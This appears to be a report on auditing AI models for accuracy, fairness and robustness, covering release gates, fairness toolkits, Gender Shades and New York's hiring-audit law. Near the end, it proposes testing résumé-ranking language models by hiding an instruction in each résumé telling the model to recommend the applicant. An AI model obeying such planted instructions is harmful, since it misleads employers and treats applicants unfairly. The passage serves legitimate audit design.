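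Natural faults could be harder to find than planted ones, because the narrow training used to plant a fault leaves detectable traces inside the model, while a fault that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out. They could also be easier to find, since nobody has trained the model to hide them. The sandbagging game shows how much harder deliberate concealment can make faults to find. Researchers therefore can't apply a detection rate from these experiments to a different kind of fault, such as the loan model's low robust accuracy in group B. To measure how well a combined tool finds that fault, they would need to train credit models with robust-accuracy gaps of known sizes, mix in models without a gap, and count the gaps the tool finds and its false alarms.

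## User studies, interviews and surveys: how developers use audit results

When a model fails a test, someone has to decide what to do about it. A release gate automates part of that decision by blocking or allowing the model's release according to its test results. Most evidence on how developers use such results comes from small user studies, interviews and surveys. Structured tests seem to help people find faults, but developers often adapt the problem to suit the tool, and few tools support the work that should follow a finding.

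### From verdicts to a release decision

A workable procedure for the lender has five steps:

1. Before testing, the lender marks each criterion as blocking or advisory. Missing a blocking criterion stops the release, and missing an advisory one starts an investigation.
2. The tool gives each criterion a verdict. The criterion is met if the whole confidence interval lies on the right side of the threshold, not met if the whole interval lies on the wrong side, and inconclusive otherwise. A test that did not run also counts as inconclusive.
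3. Every criterion that is not met or inconclusive gets an owner, a named person who must propose a repair or further tests by a fixed date.
4. After any repair, the tool reruns all three modules, because a repair can improve one measure and worsen another.
5. If the lender wants to release the model anyway, a manager outside the development team signs an exception with a reason and an expiry date.

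Developers can't assume that a repair has worked. *Fairness Testing* (2017), which introduced the Themis technique, examined 20 programs, 12 of them from earlier research aimed at avoiding discrimination. Methods for removing discrimination often failed, and in the worst case a program discriminated against 98% of one subset of its possible inputs.

*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar gate. Continuous integration is the practice of testing software automatically after every change. A team using ease.ml/ci sets its conditions beforehand, for example that a new model must be two percentage points more accurate than the old one, or that it may change at most 10% of the old one's predictions. The system compares confidence intervals with each condition and returns true, false or unknown. Users decide in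 advance whether an unknown result counts as a pass or a fail. A lender testing a new credit model could reasonably count an unknown result as a fail, since it can keep its current process while it collects more data.

Suppose the lender adds a minimum impact ratio of 0.8 to its earlier criteria. The main verdicts are then:

| Criterion | Result | 95% interval | Verdict | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
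| Robust accuracy in group B of at least 65% | 60% | 55.2% to 64.8% | Not met | Blocking |
| Accuracy in group B of at least 80% | 80% | 76.1% to 83.9% | Inconclusive | Blocking |
| Equal opportunity gap of at most 5 points | 10 points | 3.8 to 16.2 points | Inconclusive | Blocking |
| Impact ratio of at least 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.62 to 0.78 | Not met | Advisory |

The robust accuracy result alone is enough to stop the release. The owner of the two inconclusive results needs more test cases to tell whether the model needs repair.

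The impact ratio clearly misses its threshold too, but it would make a poor blocking criterion. Even a perfect model would miss the threshold, so developers could reach 0.8 only by approving people who would default or refusing people who would repay. As an advisory criterion, the ratio can prompt the lender to ask why the model refuses creditworthy applicants twice as often in group B. If a law or regulator imposes the threshold, the lender can't treat it as advisory.

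Several repairs are available:

| Repair | What it could improve | What it could worsen |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the cut-off for group B | Impact ratio and equal opportunity gap | Accuracy and precision in group B |
| Raise the cut-off for group A | Impact ratio | Access to loans for creditworthy people in group A |
| Adversarial training | Robust accuracy | Accuracy |
| More training data from group B | Accuracy and robust accuracy in group B | The schedule, since loans take years to repay |
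| Checks on payslips | Robust accuracy, because applicants can alter less | Speed, and access for people without regular payslips |
| Human review of applications near the cut-off | Decisions that small changes could overturn | Cost and consistency |

Lowering group B's cut-off enough to reach an impact ratio of 0.8 means approving 31 more people. Applicants just below the cut-off are hard to judge, so suppose 15 of the 31 would repay and 16 would default. The equal opportunity gap shrinks from 10 points to 2.5, but correct decisions in group B fall from 320 to 319, which puts accuracy just below 80%, and precision drops from 80% to 76%. Small changes in their forms could also cost the 15 newly approved creditworthy applicants their approval. With this few applicants, a measured ratio of 0.80 is inconclusive, and it would have to be about 0.88 for the tool to report that the model meets the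 criterion. Using a separate cut-off for each group also makes group membership part of the decision, which the law may forbid.

Adversarial training addresses the robustness failure directly. Another 20 of group B's 400 decisions would have to withstand the attacks to reach 65%, and about 40 more than now to give a clear pass. But group B has exactly the 320 correct decisions it needs for 80% accuracy, so losing even one would put it below that level.

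The last two repairs change the lender's process rather than the model. If staff actually check payslips, the lender can write a new robustness claim with a tighter limit on changes to income, and record the reason. With human review, the tool would have to test the model and the reviewers together, which is impractical because reviewers would have to answer 824,000 queries.

If no repair is ready in time, the lender might want to release the model for small loans only. The exception should state that the model fails the robustness criterion in group B, set the maximum loan and expire after, say, six months. An auditor should later check how many exceptions the lender has granted, because the gate has little effect if managers routinely override it.

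### Whether structured tests help people find faults

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in an experiment with CheckList, their method for testing language models. CheckList provides a list of ten abilities to test, among them fairness and coping with negation, typing errors and changes of name. It also provides software that turns a template such as "I didn't love the food" into hundreds of similar sentences.

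The researchers recruited 18 people with at least intermediate experience of language models, 8 from industry and 10 from universities. Each had two hours to test a model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. A third of them worked without help, a third received the list, and a third received both the list and the templates. The averages were:

| | No help | List only | List and templates |
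|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases in each test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Faults worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the list. The templates multiplied the number of test cases, but people who used them found, on average, less than one additional serious fault each, a difference that could easily be chance with six people in each group. The people without help tested only four of the ten abilities, and none of them wrote a fairness test. A combined audit tool might therefore be useful simply because it reminds developers to test fairness.

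Participants judged for themselves how serious each fault was, which could have favoured the new method, but someone who had written no tests rated the faults again and the totals were nearly identical. The study counted the faults people found in a 2020 model and did not track what happened to those faults afterwards. Current models pass more of these simple tests, so participants might now find fewer faults in two hours.

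Ribeiro and colleagues also spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for a commercial model that classifies text as positive or negative. The team had tested it extensively and corrected it after customers' complaints, but in the researchers' own tests it had misclassified every sentence of the type "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." The team came up with about 30 tests and ran about 20 of them with the researchers' help. They found many new faults and planned to fix them in the next version. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because there was no comparison group and the lead researcher also worked for Microsoft, but it suggests that a list can help even experienced testers.

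### What developers do with fairness toolkits

In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) observed eleven practitioners who had encountered fairness problems in their jobs but had never used a fairness toolkit. The participants built a model to decide which pupils at Portuguese schools needed extra tutoring. They then had about half an hour to explore two free toolkits, IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, which Microsoft started, before using one of them. They described their thoughts aloud as they worked.

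Participants relied on personal experience and rules of thumb to decide which groups to compare. A former teacher worried about parents' jobs, because teachers may expect more from the children of educated parents. Nine participants assumed that sex was a sensitive field, and seven of them tried to fix unfairness by removing or ignoring such fields. "To make the model fair, I'd rather just remove it," one said. None of the seven considered whether other fields might stand in for the ones they removed. This fix would not help with the loan model, because its decisions depend on the postcode, not the recorded group.

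The toolkits also influenced which problem participants chose to solve. Seven had first planned to predict a number, such as a pupil's grade, but five of them switched to yes-or-no predictions after seeing that both toolkits supported these better. Two participants objected that a toolkit shouldn't determine the type of model. Most participants also copied code from the toolkits' simple examples, even though they had said that a fairness analysis needs advice from experts on the subject.

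The short session may have encouraged shortcuts, but participants said they would do the same at work. A separate survey by Deng and colleagues supports this, since 14 of the 24 practitioners who answered the relevant question would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem. When asked whether their organisation had a defined process for fairness, 5 of 31 said it did, 15 said it didn't and 11 weren't sure. Only 21 people completed the whole survey. People who care about fairness were probably more likely to respond, so the true share with a defined process could be lower.

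AI Fairness 360 offers more than 71 measures of bias, and several participants struggled to tell what the measures meant or when to use them. An audit tool could help by starting with questions about the decision. For the lender, useful questions would include who is harmed by a wrong refusal and whether the repayment records are reliable. The tool could also warn users who delete a sensitive field, as Deng and colleagues suggest. Participants liked charts they could show to managers, which matters because 22 of 24 survey respondents said stakeholder demand affects whether they test for fairness.

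### Many tools for evaluation and few for follow-up

Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, looked at a much wider range of tools. They collected 390, including software, checklists and guides, and interviewed 35 audit practitioners from 24 organisations. They then sorted the tools by the stage of an audit that each one supports:

| Stage | Number of tools |
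|---|---|
| Setting standards, with principles, checklists and documentation | 184 |
| Measuring performance, including accuracy, fairness and explanations | 116 |
| Discovering harms and choosing what to audit | 43 |
| Collecting data from the outside | 42 |
| Campaigning for change after an audit | 13 |
| Giving auditors access to a company's models or data | 12 |
| Communicating results | 2 |

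These numbers add up to more than 390, so some tools must count towards more than one stage. The first two stages have about five times as many tools as harm discovery, campaigning and communication combined. One good register of audit reports might be enough for everybody, so a low count doesn't necessarily mean that a stage needs more tools. But Ojewale and colleagues found no register at all.

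A lender's combined audit tool compares only the groups and attacks that someone has entered. If no one has entered recent immigrants as a group, for example, the tool can't report that the model handles their foreign credit records badly. Applicants, debt advisers and staff who handle complaints might notice this first. Several interviewees wanted to involve affected people for this reason, but they also warned against consulting communities for show or without paying them.

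Practitioners were not satisfied even in the stages with many tools. Some found general checklists too vague, while others thought the existing templates focused too much on fairness. One doubted the validity of some popular tools. Many auditors adapted tools or built their own. One government auditor estimated that 90% of the work was understanding the data tables and how they fit together, yet the researchers found no tool designed to help auditors with this. A clear description of every field in the lender's data might save an auditor more time than another fairness measure.

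External auditors also had to depend on the company for access. Companies had built 75% of the tools that provide controlled access to models and data, and some interviewees feared that these tools would reveal only what a company wanted to show. Companies often ask auditors to explain their purpose before granting access, which gives the company a chance to prepare.

Auditors cared about what happened after a test, but they rarely mentioned tools for this stage. One said "it should be as important to design the consequences and penalties" as the audit itself. Ojewale and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 152 practitioners, in which 62% had used existing tools but only 7% followed a standard framework for the whole audit. More than 65% said they lacked a commitment from the audited organisation to address problems within a set time. Inside a company, the decision procedure's owners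 and deadlines would provide this commitment, but an outside auditor would still need a way to enforce it.

The researchers collected the tools between August 2022 and September 2023, mostly from English-language sources, and interviewed only people in North America or Europe. Many tools have appeared since, so the exact proportions are out of date. The finding that auditors had test results but no reliable way to get the problems fixed is more likely to still hold, because the interviewees blamed this largely on money and access.

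### What practitioners want from a robustness audit

In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) tried to establish what a framework for robustness audits should include. They screened 2,890 publications, kept 74, and drew 43 requirements from them. They then asked practitioners to rate each requirement from 1 to 5. The 128 valid replies produced 5,504 ratings, of which 81.2% were a 4 (agree) or 5 (strongly agree).

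Eight of the requirements bear closely on the design of a combined tool:

| Requirement | What a tool should do | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | Help users choose tests, thresholds and repairs | 75.8% |
| Responsibility | Record who investigates, who repairs and who approves continued use | 83.6% |
| Access | List what the auditor couldn't inspect and how this limits the conclusion | 79.7% |
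| Trade-offs | Measure accuracy, fairness and other properties before and after a robustness repair | 81.3% |
| Subgroups | Compare robustness between groups | 83.6% |
| Release process | Let a failed check stop a release or restore an earlier model | 84.4% |
| Reassessment | Test again at planned intervals and after important changes | 83.6% |
| Tracking | Keep each problem open until someone resolves it or formally accepts it | 79.7% |

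The requirement on subgroups would have exposed the loan model's main fault. Most practitioners in this survey supported it, although none of the seven combined tools described earlier makes this comparison. (They rated one-line statements, and the middle column draws on the paper's longer explanations, so their agreement doesn't necessarily extend to every detail.)

Owotogbe and colleagues also analysed 586 written comments, in which respondents were more cautious than in their ratings. One warned against overburdening low-risk systems, and another against reassessing a model after every minor change. Others objected to making a particular technical set-up compulsory, since a small organisation can carry out a valid audit without an elaborate release process. Two comments led the researchers to add a 44th requirement, on models, data and services from outside suppliers. If the lender bought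 its credit scores from another company, for example, its audit should say how a change in those scores could affect the model. Respondents did not rate this requirement because it was added after the survey.

The 81% figure is weaker support than it seems. The researchers invited 1,720 people and received 143 replies, a response rate of 8.3%, and people who think robustness audits are worthwhile were probably more likely to answer. Of the 128 whose replies counted, 57% were aged 18 to 24, and 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing robustness. The statements were also hard to disagree with. For example, 87.5% agreed that an audit should check the quality of its data. Respondents did not have to choose between requirements or say what they would pay for one.

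Nobody has yet tested whether meeting these requirements improves an audit. Owotogbe and colleagues suggest having several auditors assess the same system and comparing their audits with ones done without the requirements. Planting faults in the system first would make the test stronger.

### When a gate turns a metric into a target

When a model's release depends on a test score, developers have a reason to improve the score by any means available. One way is to choose what to measure after seeing the results. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) compares this to p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one looks significant. A developer can leave out a group with poor results or switch to a more favorable metric. The loan model's groups differ by 10 points in true positive rate but only 4 in accuracy, so a developer with a 5-point limit would be tempted to define fairness as equal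 accuracy. The paper demonstrates both tricks on real datasets. It argues that safeguards against p-hacking can also prevent developers from choosing groups selectively, but that safeguards against choosing metrics selectively are still at an early stage. The decision procedure requires developers to choose the metric and groups before testing, which removes the easiest opportunity, but a developer who already knows the model well could still choose a favorable metric.

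A gate is also open to test-set erosion, because developers can resubmit a model until it passes. Renggli and colleagues calculated how much extra data a gate needs to prevent this. If developers see a pass or fail after each of $H$ submissions, there are $2^H$ possible sequences of results they might react to, and the test has to remain reliable for all of them. The number of labelled cases needed is:

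$$n=\frac{\ln 2^{H}-\ln\delta}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of exceeding it. For 32 submissions, an error of 5 percentage points and a 0.01% chance of exceeding it, the gate needs about 6,280 cases. If the developers never see the results, $H$ replaces $2^H$ in the formula and about 2,540 cases are enough.

In ease.ml/ci, one team can hold the test data and receive the results while another builds the models. The system raises an alarm when people have used a test set too often, and the old set then goes to the developers for everyday use. A compromise is to tell developers about each failure but replace the test set as soon as a model passes. This needs no more data than hiding the results, because developers see only failures until the first pass.

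The researchers replayed eight successive models that a team had entered in a competition to recognise emotions in text. The team would have wanted the gate to accept its last model, but the gate kept the seventh under all three sets of rules the researchers tried, in line with the models' accuracy on the competition's test data. This is only one team's history, but it illustrates how a gate can block a change that its developers see as an improvement.

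A lender would struggle to collect enough labelled cases for this protection. Renggli and colleagues assume that people can label a case in a few seconds, but a loan's outcome may not be known for years. By their formula, 1,000 applicants would be enough to evaluate overall accuracy seven times, to within 5 points with 95% reliability, if the verdicts were hidden from developers, but only twice if developers saw each one. Group B's 400 applicants are too few for even one evaluation at that precision. The formula is conservative, but the lender clearly can't run its sealed test after every repair.

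Secret test data also can't make up for a badly chosen criterion. Suppose the lender reaches an impact ratio of 0.8 by raising group A's cut-off and refusing 57 more people, 28 of whom would have repaid. The fairness figures all improve, with the equal opportunity gap shrinking to 3.3 points, and accuracy in group A hardly changes, but nobody in group B gains a loan. A minimum true positive rate for each group could prevent this, but only if someone thought of it beforehand. A reviewer who read a sample of the changed decisions would probably notice the problem.

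Developers would still be under pressure without the gate. Deng and colleagues' survey suggests that many teams have no fairness process and look for the quickest solution, and such teams can easily ignore an advisory report. None of these studies compared teams with and without a gate, so the case for one rests mainly on reasoning. That case is strongest for measures that are hard to improve without improving the model, such as accuracy on unseen cases, or robust accuracy when the testers keep adding new attacks. The impact ratio is easier to manipulate, so a bad result should lead to an investigation before anyone orders a repair.

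## Audits of deployed systems and what followed

Outside auditors cannot block a product's release, but they can publish what they find and test the product again later to see whether it has changed. Researchers did this with face-analysis software in 2017 and 2018. New York City required employers to publish audits of their hiring software, but it is much harder to tell what that achieved.

### Gender Shades

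In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) audited three commercial products that guess from a photograph whether someone is male or female, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). They tested the products in April and May 2017 with black-box access, much like that of a developer building an app on them.

Existing test sets contained few darker-skinned women. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, they made up 4.4% of the people. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the top three points as darker. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new set. The error rates were:

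| Product | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

(The paper defines its error rate as one minus precision, but the figures only add up if they are the share of each group that the product got wrong.)

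The mix of people in a test set can hide a fault like this. If IBM's product had the same error rate in each group but were tested on the mix of people in IJB-A, its overall error rate would be about 5% instead of 12.1%. Splitting the results by sex alone or skin type alone also understates the problem. IBM's product misclassified 20.3% of women and 22.4% of darker-skinned people, but 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

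Photo quality was another possible explanation, because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. The researchers checked this with the 437 South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and included people of all skin types. The products still misclassified 23.8% to 36.0% of darker-skinned women, but at most 1.6% of lighter-skinned men.

The audit measured accuracy and compared it between groups, but it did not test robustness. It used official portraits, which are easy cases, and Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on everyday photographs. They also did not try to fool the software, which other researchers later did in *Two-Face* (2021), an adversarial audit of commercial face recognition systems.

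### The second test

The researchers sent the companies the paper in December 2017 with company names removed, and published it with the names in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same portraits in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

| Product | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 |
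|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |

All three named companies had released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about six months. The improvement is far too large to be chance. Microsoft's product, for example, went from about 56 mistakes on 271 darker-skinned women to about 4. The products had been bad at recognising this group, and improving on it did not lower the companies' overall accuracy.

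IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, which is good evidence that the audit at least influenced them. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks, because nobody had tested their products in 2017. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 49% then, it would have improved as much as IBM's without anyone naming the company. Raji and Buolamwini also didn't choose the two companies at random. They picked Amazon because police forces were using its software, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit, which means the audit had already affected it. A stronger experiment would test all five companies at the start, name a random selection of them, and then test all five again. Even that would cover only five of the many products on sale.

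It is also unclear whether the products improved in general or only on these portraits. The researchers had not shared the test set, but the paper contained enough information for a company to rebuild it. IBM tested its new version on a similar set and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, whereas Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97%. The rates differed largely because IBM counted only answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. A developer can make a product look more accurate by leaving out hard cases, so an acceptance criterion should state how low-confidence answers are treated.

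### Whether anyone should use the product

A low error rate on this test doesn't make a product suitable for police work, because guessing someone's sex is a different task from deciding whether two photographs show the same person. In a later, expanded version of their paper, Raji and Buolamwini cite a 2019 study in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-matching algorithms. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones.

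*Saving Face* (Raji, Buolamwini and colleagues, 2020) argues that audits can harm the people they are supposed to protect, and sets out five ethical concerns for auditors of face recognition. One risk is that a narrow audit encourages companies to fix only the groups and tasks it measured. The paper also describes harm from the repairs themselves. To improve its training data, IBM built a collection of faces from photographs on Flickr, whose users could not have known that they were contributing to face recognition. A system that recognises everyone equally well may also be a more effective tool for unwanted surveillance.

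The companies' later decisions support the view that the error rate was not the main question. In June 2020, after large protests for racial equality in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market and Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year. Microsoft said it would not sell to police until there was a federal law, even though its product had made almost no mistakes in the second test. Campaigners and politicians had cited Gender Shades in their demands, so the audit may have contributed, but its effect cannot be separated from that of the protests.

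### What New York's law measures

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It covers software that scores, ranks or classifies people for hiring or promotion. An employer who uses such a tool must have it independently audited every year, publish the results, and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor calculates the impact ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (2023), a critique of this measure, shows that it can miss bias elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose there are 100 applicants in each of two groups, and 50 in each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 18 of them are from one group, the ratio for interviews is 0.11.

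The law does not require the auditor to check whether the tool works. A tool that scored people at random would have an impact ratio close to 1, given enough applicants. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an automated interview entirely in German and got 6 out of 9 for her English. An impact ratio can't detect that kind of fault because it doesn't compare scores with the right answers. It also doesn't show whether applicants can raise their scores by copying phrases from the job advertisement into their résumés. An audit like this would also have missed the loan model's low robust accuracy in group B.

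The rules also set no pass mark, so an employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and go on using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The rules leave further choices to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that they don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. An audit of the tool alone would miss the disparity if the tool passed equal shares of each group to recruiters who then rejected most of one group.

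### Employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, weights it more heavily than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a résumé scorer 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and a written test 25% therefore needs an audit. An employer that gives the same scorer 33%, the interview 34% and the test 33% doesn't, so its applicants lose the law's protection.

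SHRM, an association for human resources managers, reports that the city narrowed the law's scope late in drafting. It quotes the journalist Hilke Schellmann calling the law "absolutely toothless" because employers have so much discretion over whether to comply.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted a report.

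These low numbers don't prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover them, put the report somewhere hard to find, or sent notices to applicants by email. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers who comply but not those who violate the law. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. One employer had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York but kept using them elsewhere, so its behaviour had changed but the tools had not improved. The sample came mainly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it may not represent restaurants or warehouses.

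The published results look good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work*, by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. One employer in the Cornell study had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began.

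An employer covered by the New York law may save money by keeping a bad result secret. The fine is $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. The Gender Shades researchers chose which products to test and published the results whether or not the companies liked them. Under the New York law, the employer controls both steps, so the published ratios are a poor guide to the tools in use. Researchers also can't tell whether discrimination has fallen, because there is no central register or record of ratios from before the law.

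### Inside the published reports

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports 19 audits published in the law's first six months. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 from July 2023 to early November 2024. Some of the increase may come from a more thorough search, since employers post the reports on their own websites in different formats.

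Gerchick and colleagues found problems with the data in these reports. Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and leaving those applicants out can change the result. Suppose a tool selects 120 of 400 men and 108 of 400 women, an impact ratio of 0.90. Another 200 applicants didn't state their sex, and the tool selected 50 of them. If 35 of those 50 were men, and 90 of the 150 it rejected were women, the true ratio would be 0.78. Gerchick and colleagues show that these tools could often breach the 80% rule once missing data are taken into account.

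The rules allow auditors to leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because a ratio based on a few people is unreliable. In the Cornell study's reports, this exclusion removed a fifth of the ratios, mostly those for indigenous applicants. An auditor could instead publish the numbers with a confidence interval, or combine several years of data.

Employers who use the same vendor's tool may combine their data for an audit. Combining data can also hide a disparity at one employer. Suppose one employer's tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.60. If the audit also includes employers where the tool selected 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women, the pooled ratio is 0.96, which would badly mislead someone applying to the first employer. Gerchick and colleagues criticise reports that don't make clear how they combined their data, and reports that make questionable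 use of "test data" in place of real applicants' records.

Better software can solve only part of this. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe a program they built to carry out the audits required by Local Law 144. They work for Eticas.ai, an AI auditing company, so they have an interest in promoting such tools, but they still report difficulties, including the data requirements, the reliability of the data and the choice of measures. A program can calculate the ratio of two selection rates, but it can't determine the sex of an applicant who didn't answer or make a vendor hand over its records. Auditors also often can't access the vendor's software or training data, because the law puts its duties on the employer and most employers rent their tools.

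### Language models that help with hiring

The law's definition seems to cover an employer's use of a language model to rank job applicants if the ranking outweighs everything else. If the model instead writes a paragraph about each applicant for a recruiter, the employer could argue that this isn't a "simplified output" such as a score or ranking, even if the recruiter always follows the model's advice.

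An audit of all three properties would be practical for such a product. The auditor could measure accuracy by having experienced recruiters judge 500 real applications independently and checking how often the model agrees with them. Matched pairs made from the same applications would test for unequal treatment. To test robustness, the auditor could hide an instruction in each résumé telling the model to recommend the applicant, and check how often this works for each group.

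*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) points out that well-known audits and the laws concentrate on high-stakes uses such as hiring. The researchers instead sampled everyday activities for an AI agent and looked for differences in how it treated people. They also examined whether the size of a difference predicts which cases people think are most important, as auditors who rely on impact ratios more or less assume. They didn't measure how well the agents did the tasks or how easily someone could mislead them.

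### Enforcement up to 2026

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, and at first it relied on complaints. Applicants rarely know that an employer has used an automated tool, let alone whether the law covers it, so few can complain.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance checks. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department had found one case of possible non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 among the same companies. These were only potential violations, since the staff faced the same uncertainty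 about scope as the Cornell students, but the gap clearly shows that the department's check missed things a careful reader could see.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the review made 13 recommendations and the department promised to adopt most of them. The law was still in place in September 2026, when the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) cited it as an example of cities acting without a broad national law. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) told businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department, which had a new commissioner, more money and more staff. That warning was about the department's work in general. More inspectors should find more missing reports, but an employer could still stay outside the law by giving the tool slightly less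 weight.

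## Laws, agreements and pilot audits: what makes an audit independent

An auditor can come from outside a company and still have little independence. New York City's hiring law requires employers to publish their audit results, but the employer hires the auditor, and some employers have paid for an audit and then not published it. For outsiders to rely on an audit, the auditor must be competent, be free of the company's money and influence, have access to the right material, use criteria that the company did not choose, and have the right to publish. Someone must also check the auditor's work, and the company must act on the findings. A combined audit tool can help meet each of these conditions but can't guarantee any of them.

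Recent proposals and laws focus on frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models. Their audits deal mainly with dangers such as cyberattacks and stolen models, and much less with fairness. But a lender's auditor would need the same kind of independence.

### Money and influence

A fairness module calculates the same impact ratio whoever pays for the run, but a company can still pick a lenient auditor, and an auditor who wants the job again next year has a reason to avoid bad news. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors' pay should never depend on the result, but they note that auditors would still hope for future work. They write that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries, and they call for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay auditors.

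An auditor can also depend too heavily on one client. In other fields, the limit is typically 10% or 15% of the auditor's annual fees. This would be hard to meet in AI because few companies build frontier models, and even an auditor with six equal clients would earn 16.7% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could also serve other kinds of clients. They want auditors to keep audits strictly separate from consulting, since an auditor who helped design a safety process would later be judging their own work.

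Many experts own shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares directly but let other team members take part if they disclose theirs. People who move between a company and its auditor, in either direction, would face a waiting period. If this leaves too few experts, a recent employee could do one narrow technical task as a subcontractor. A lead auditor might then lead in name only while a subcontractor does the actual audit. Requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings is one remedy, and it has improved results in financial auditing.

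Software can store a register of declared interests next to the test results, but it can't detect an interest that somebody hides.

### Competence

An audit tool passes on some of its developers' knowledge. In the CheckList experiment, people who had a simple list of abilities to test found more serious faults than those without one. But a tool can't judge whether a lender has a good reason to use postcodes, or look for a fault that nobody wrote a test for.

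Frontier audits need expertise in fields as different as biological weapons and corporate governance. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit. They also want an accreditation programme with a basic qualification and specialist endorsements, and they suggest training academic researchers, who already have many of the technical skills.

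The auditor's role is often vague. Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 works on audits that cover the system around a model as well as the model itself. Only 44.8% of them used the word "auditor", and most of those did not indicate the auditor's position, qualifications or skills.

Competent auditors may also turn down the riskiest work. An auditing firm usually has far less money than the company it audits, and a lawsuit over a critical report could ruin the firm. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice. The protection has to be narrow, because otherwise it could leave neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm the audit should have prevented.

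### Access beyond queries

Casper and colleagues give several reasons why sending inputs and reading outputs is not enough for a rigorous audit. Nobody can try every possible input, so an auditor can prove that a failure exists but can't rule one out without further assumptions. Queries also test all the parts of a product together. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked it, in which case the danger would return if someone got around the filter. A company that knows the test cases can correct the model's answers to those and leave the underlying fault in place. A list of bad answers also gives developers little idea of what to repair.

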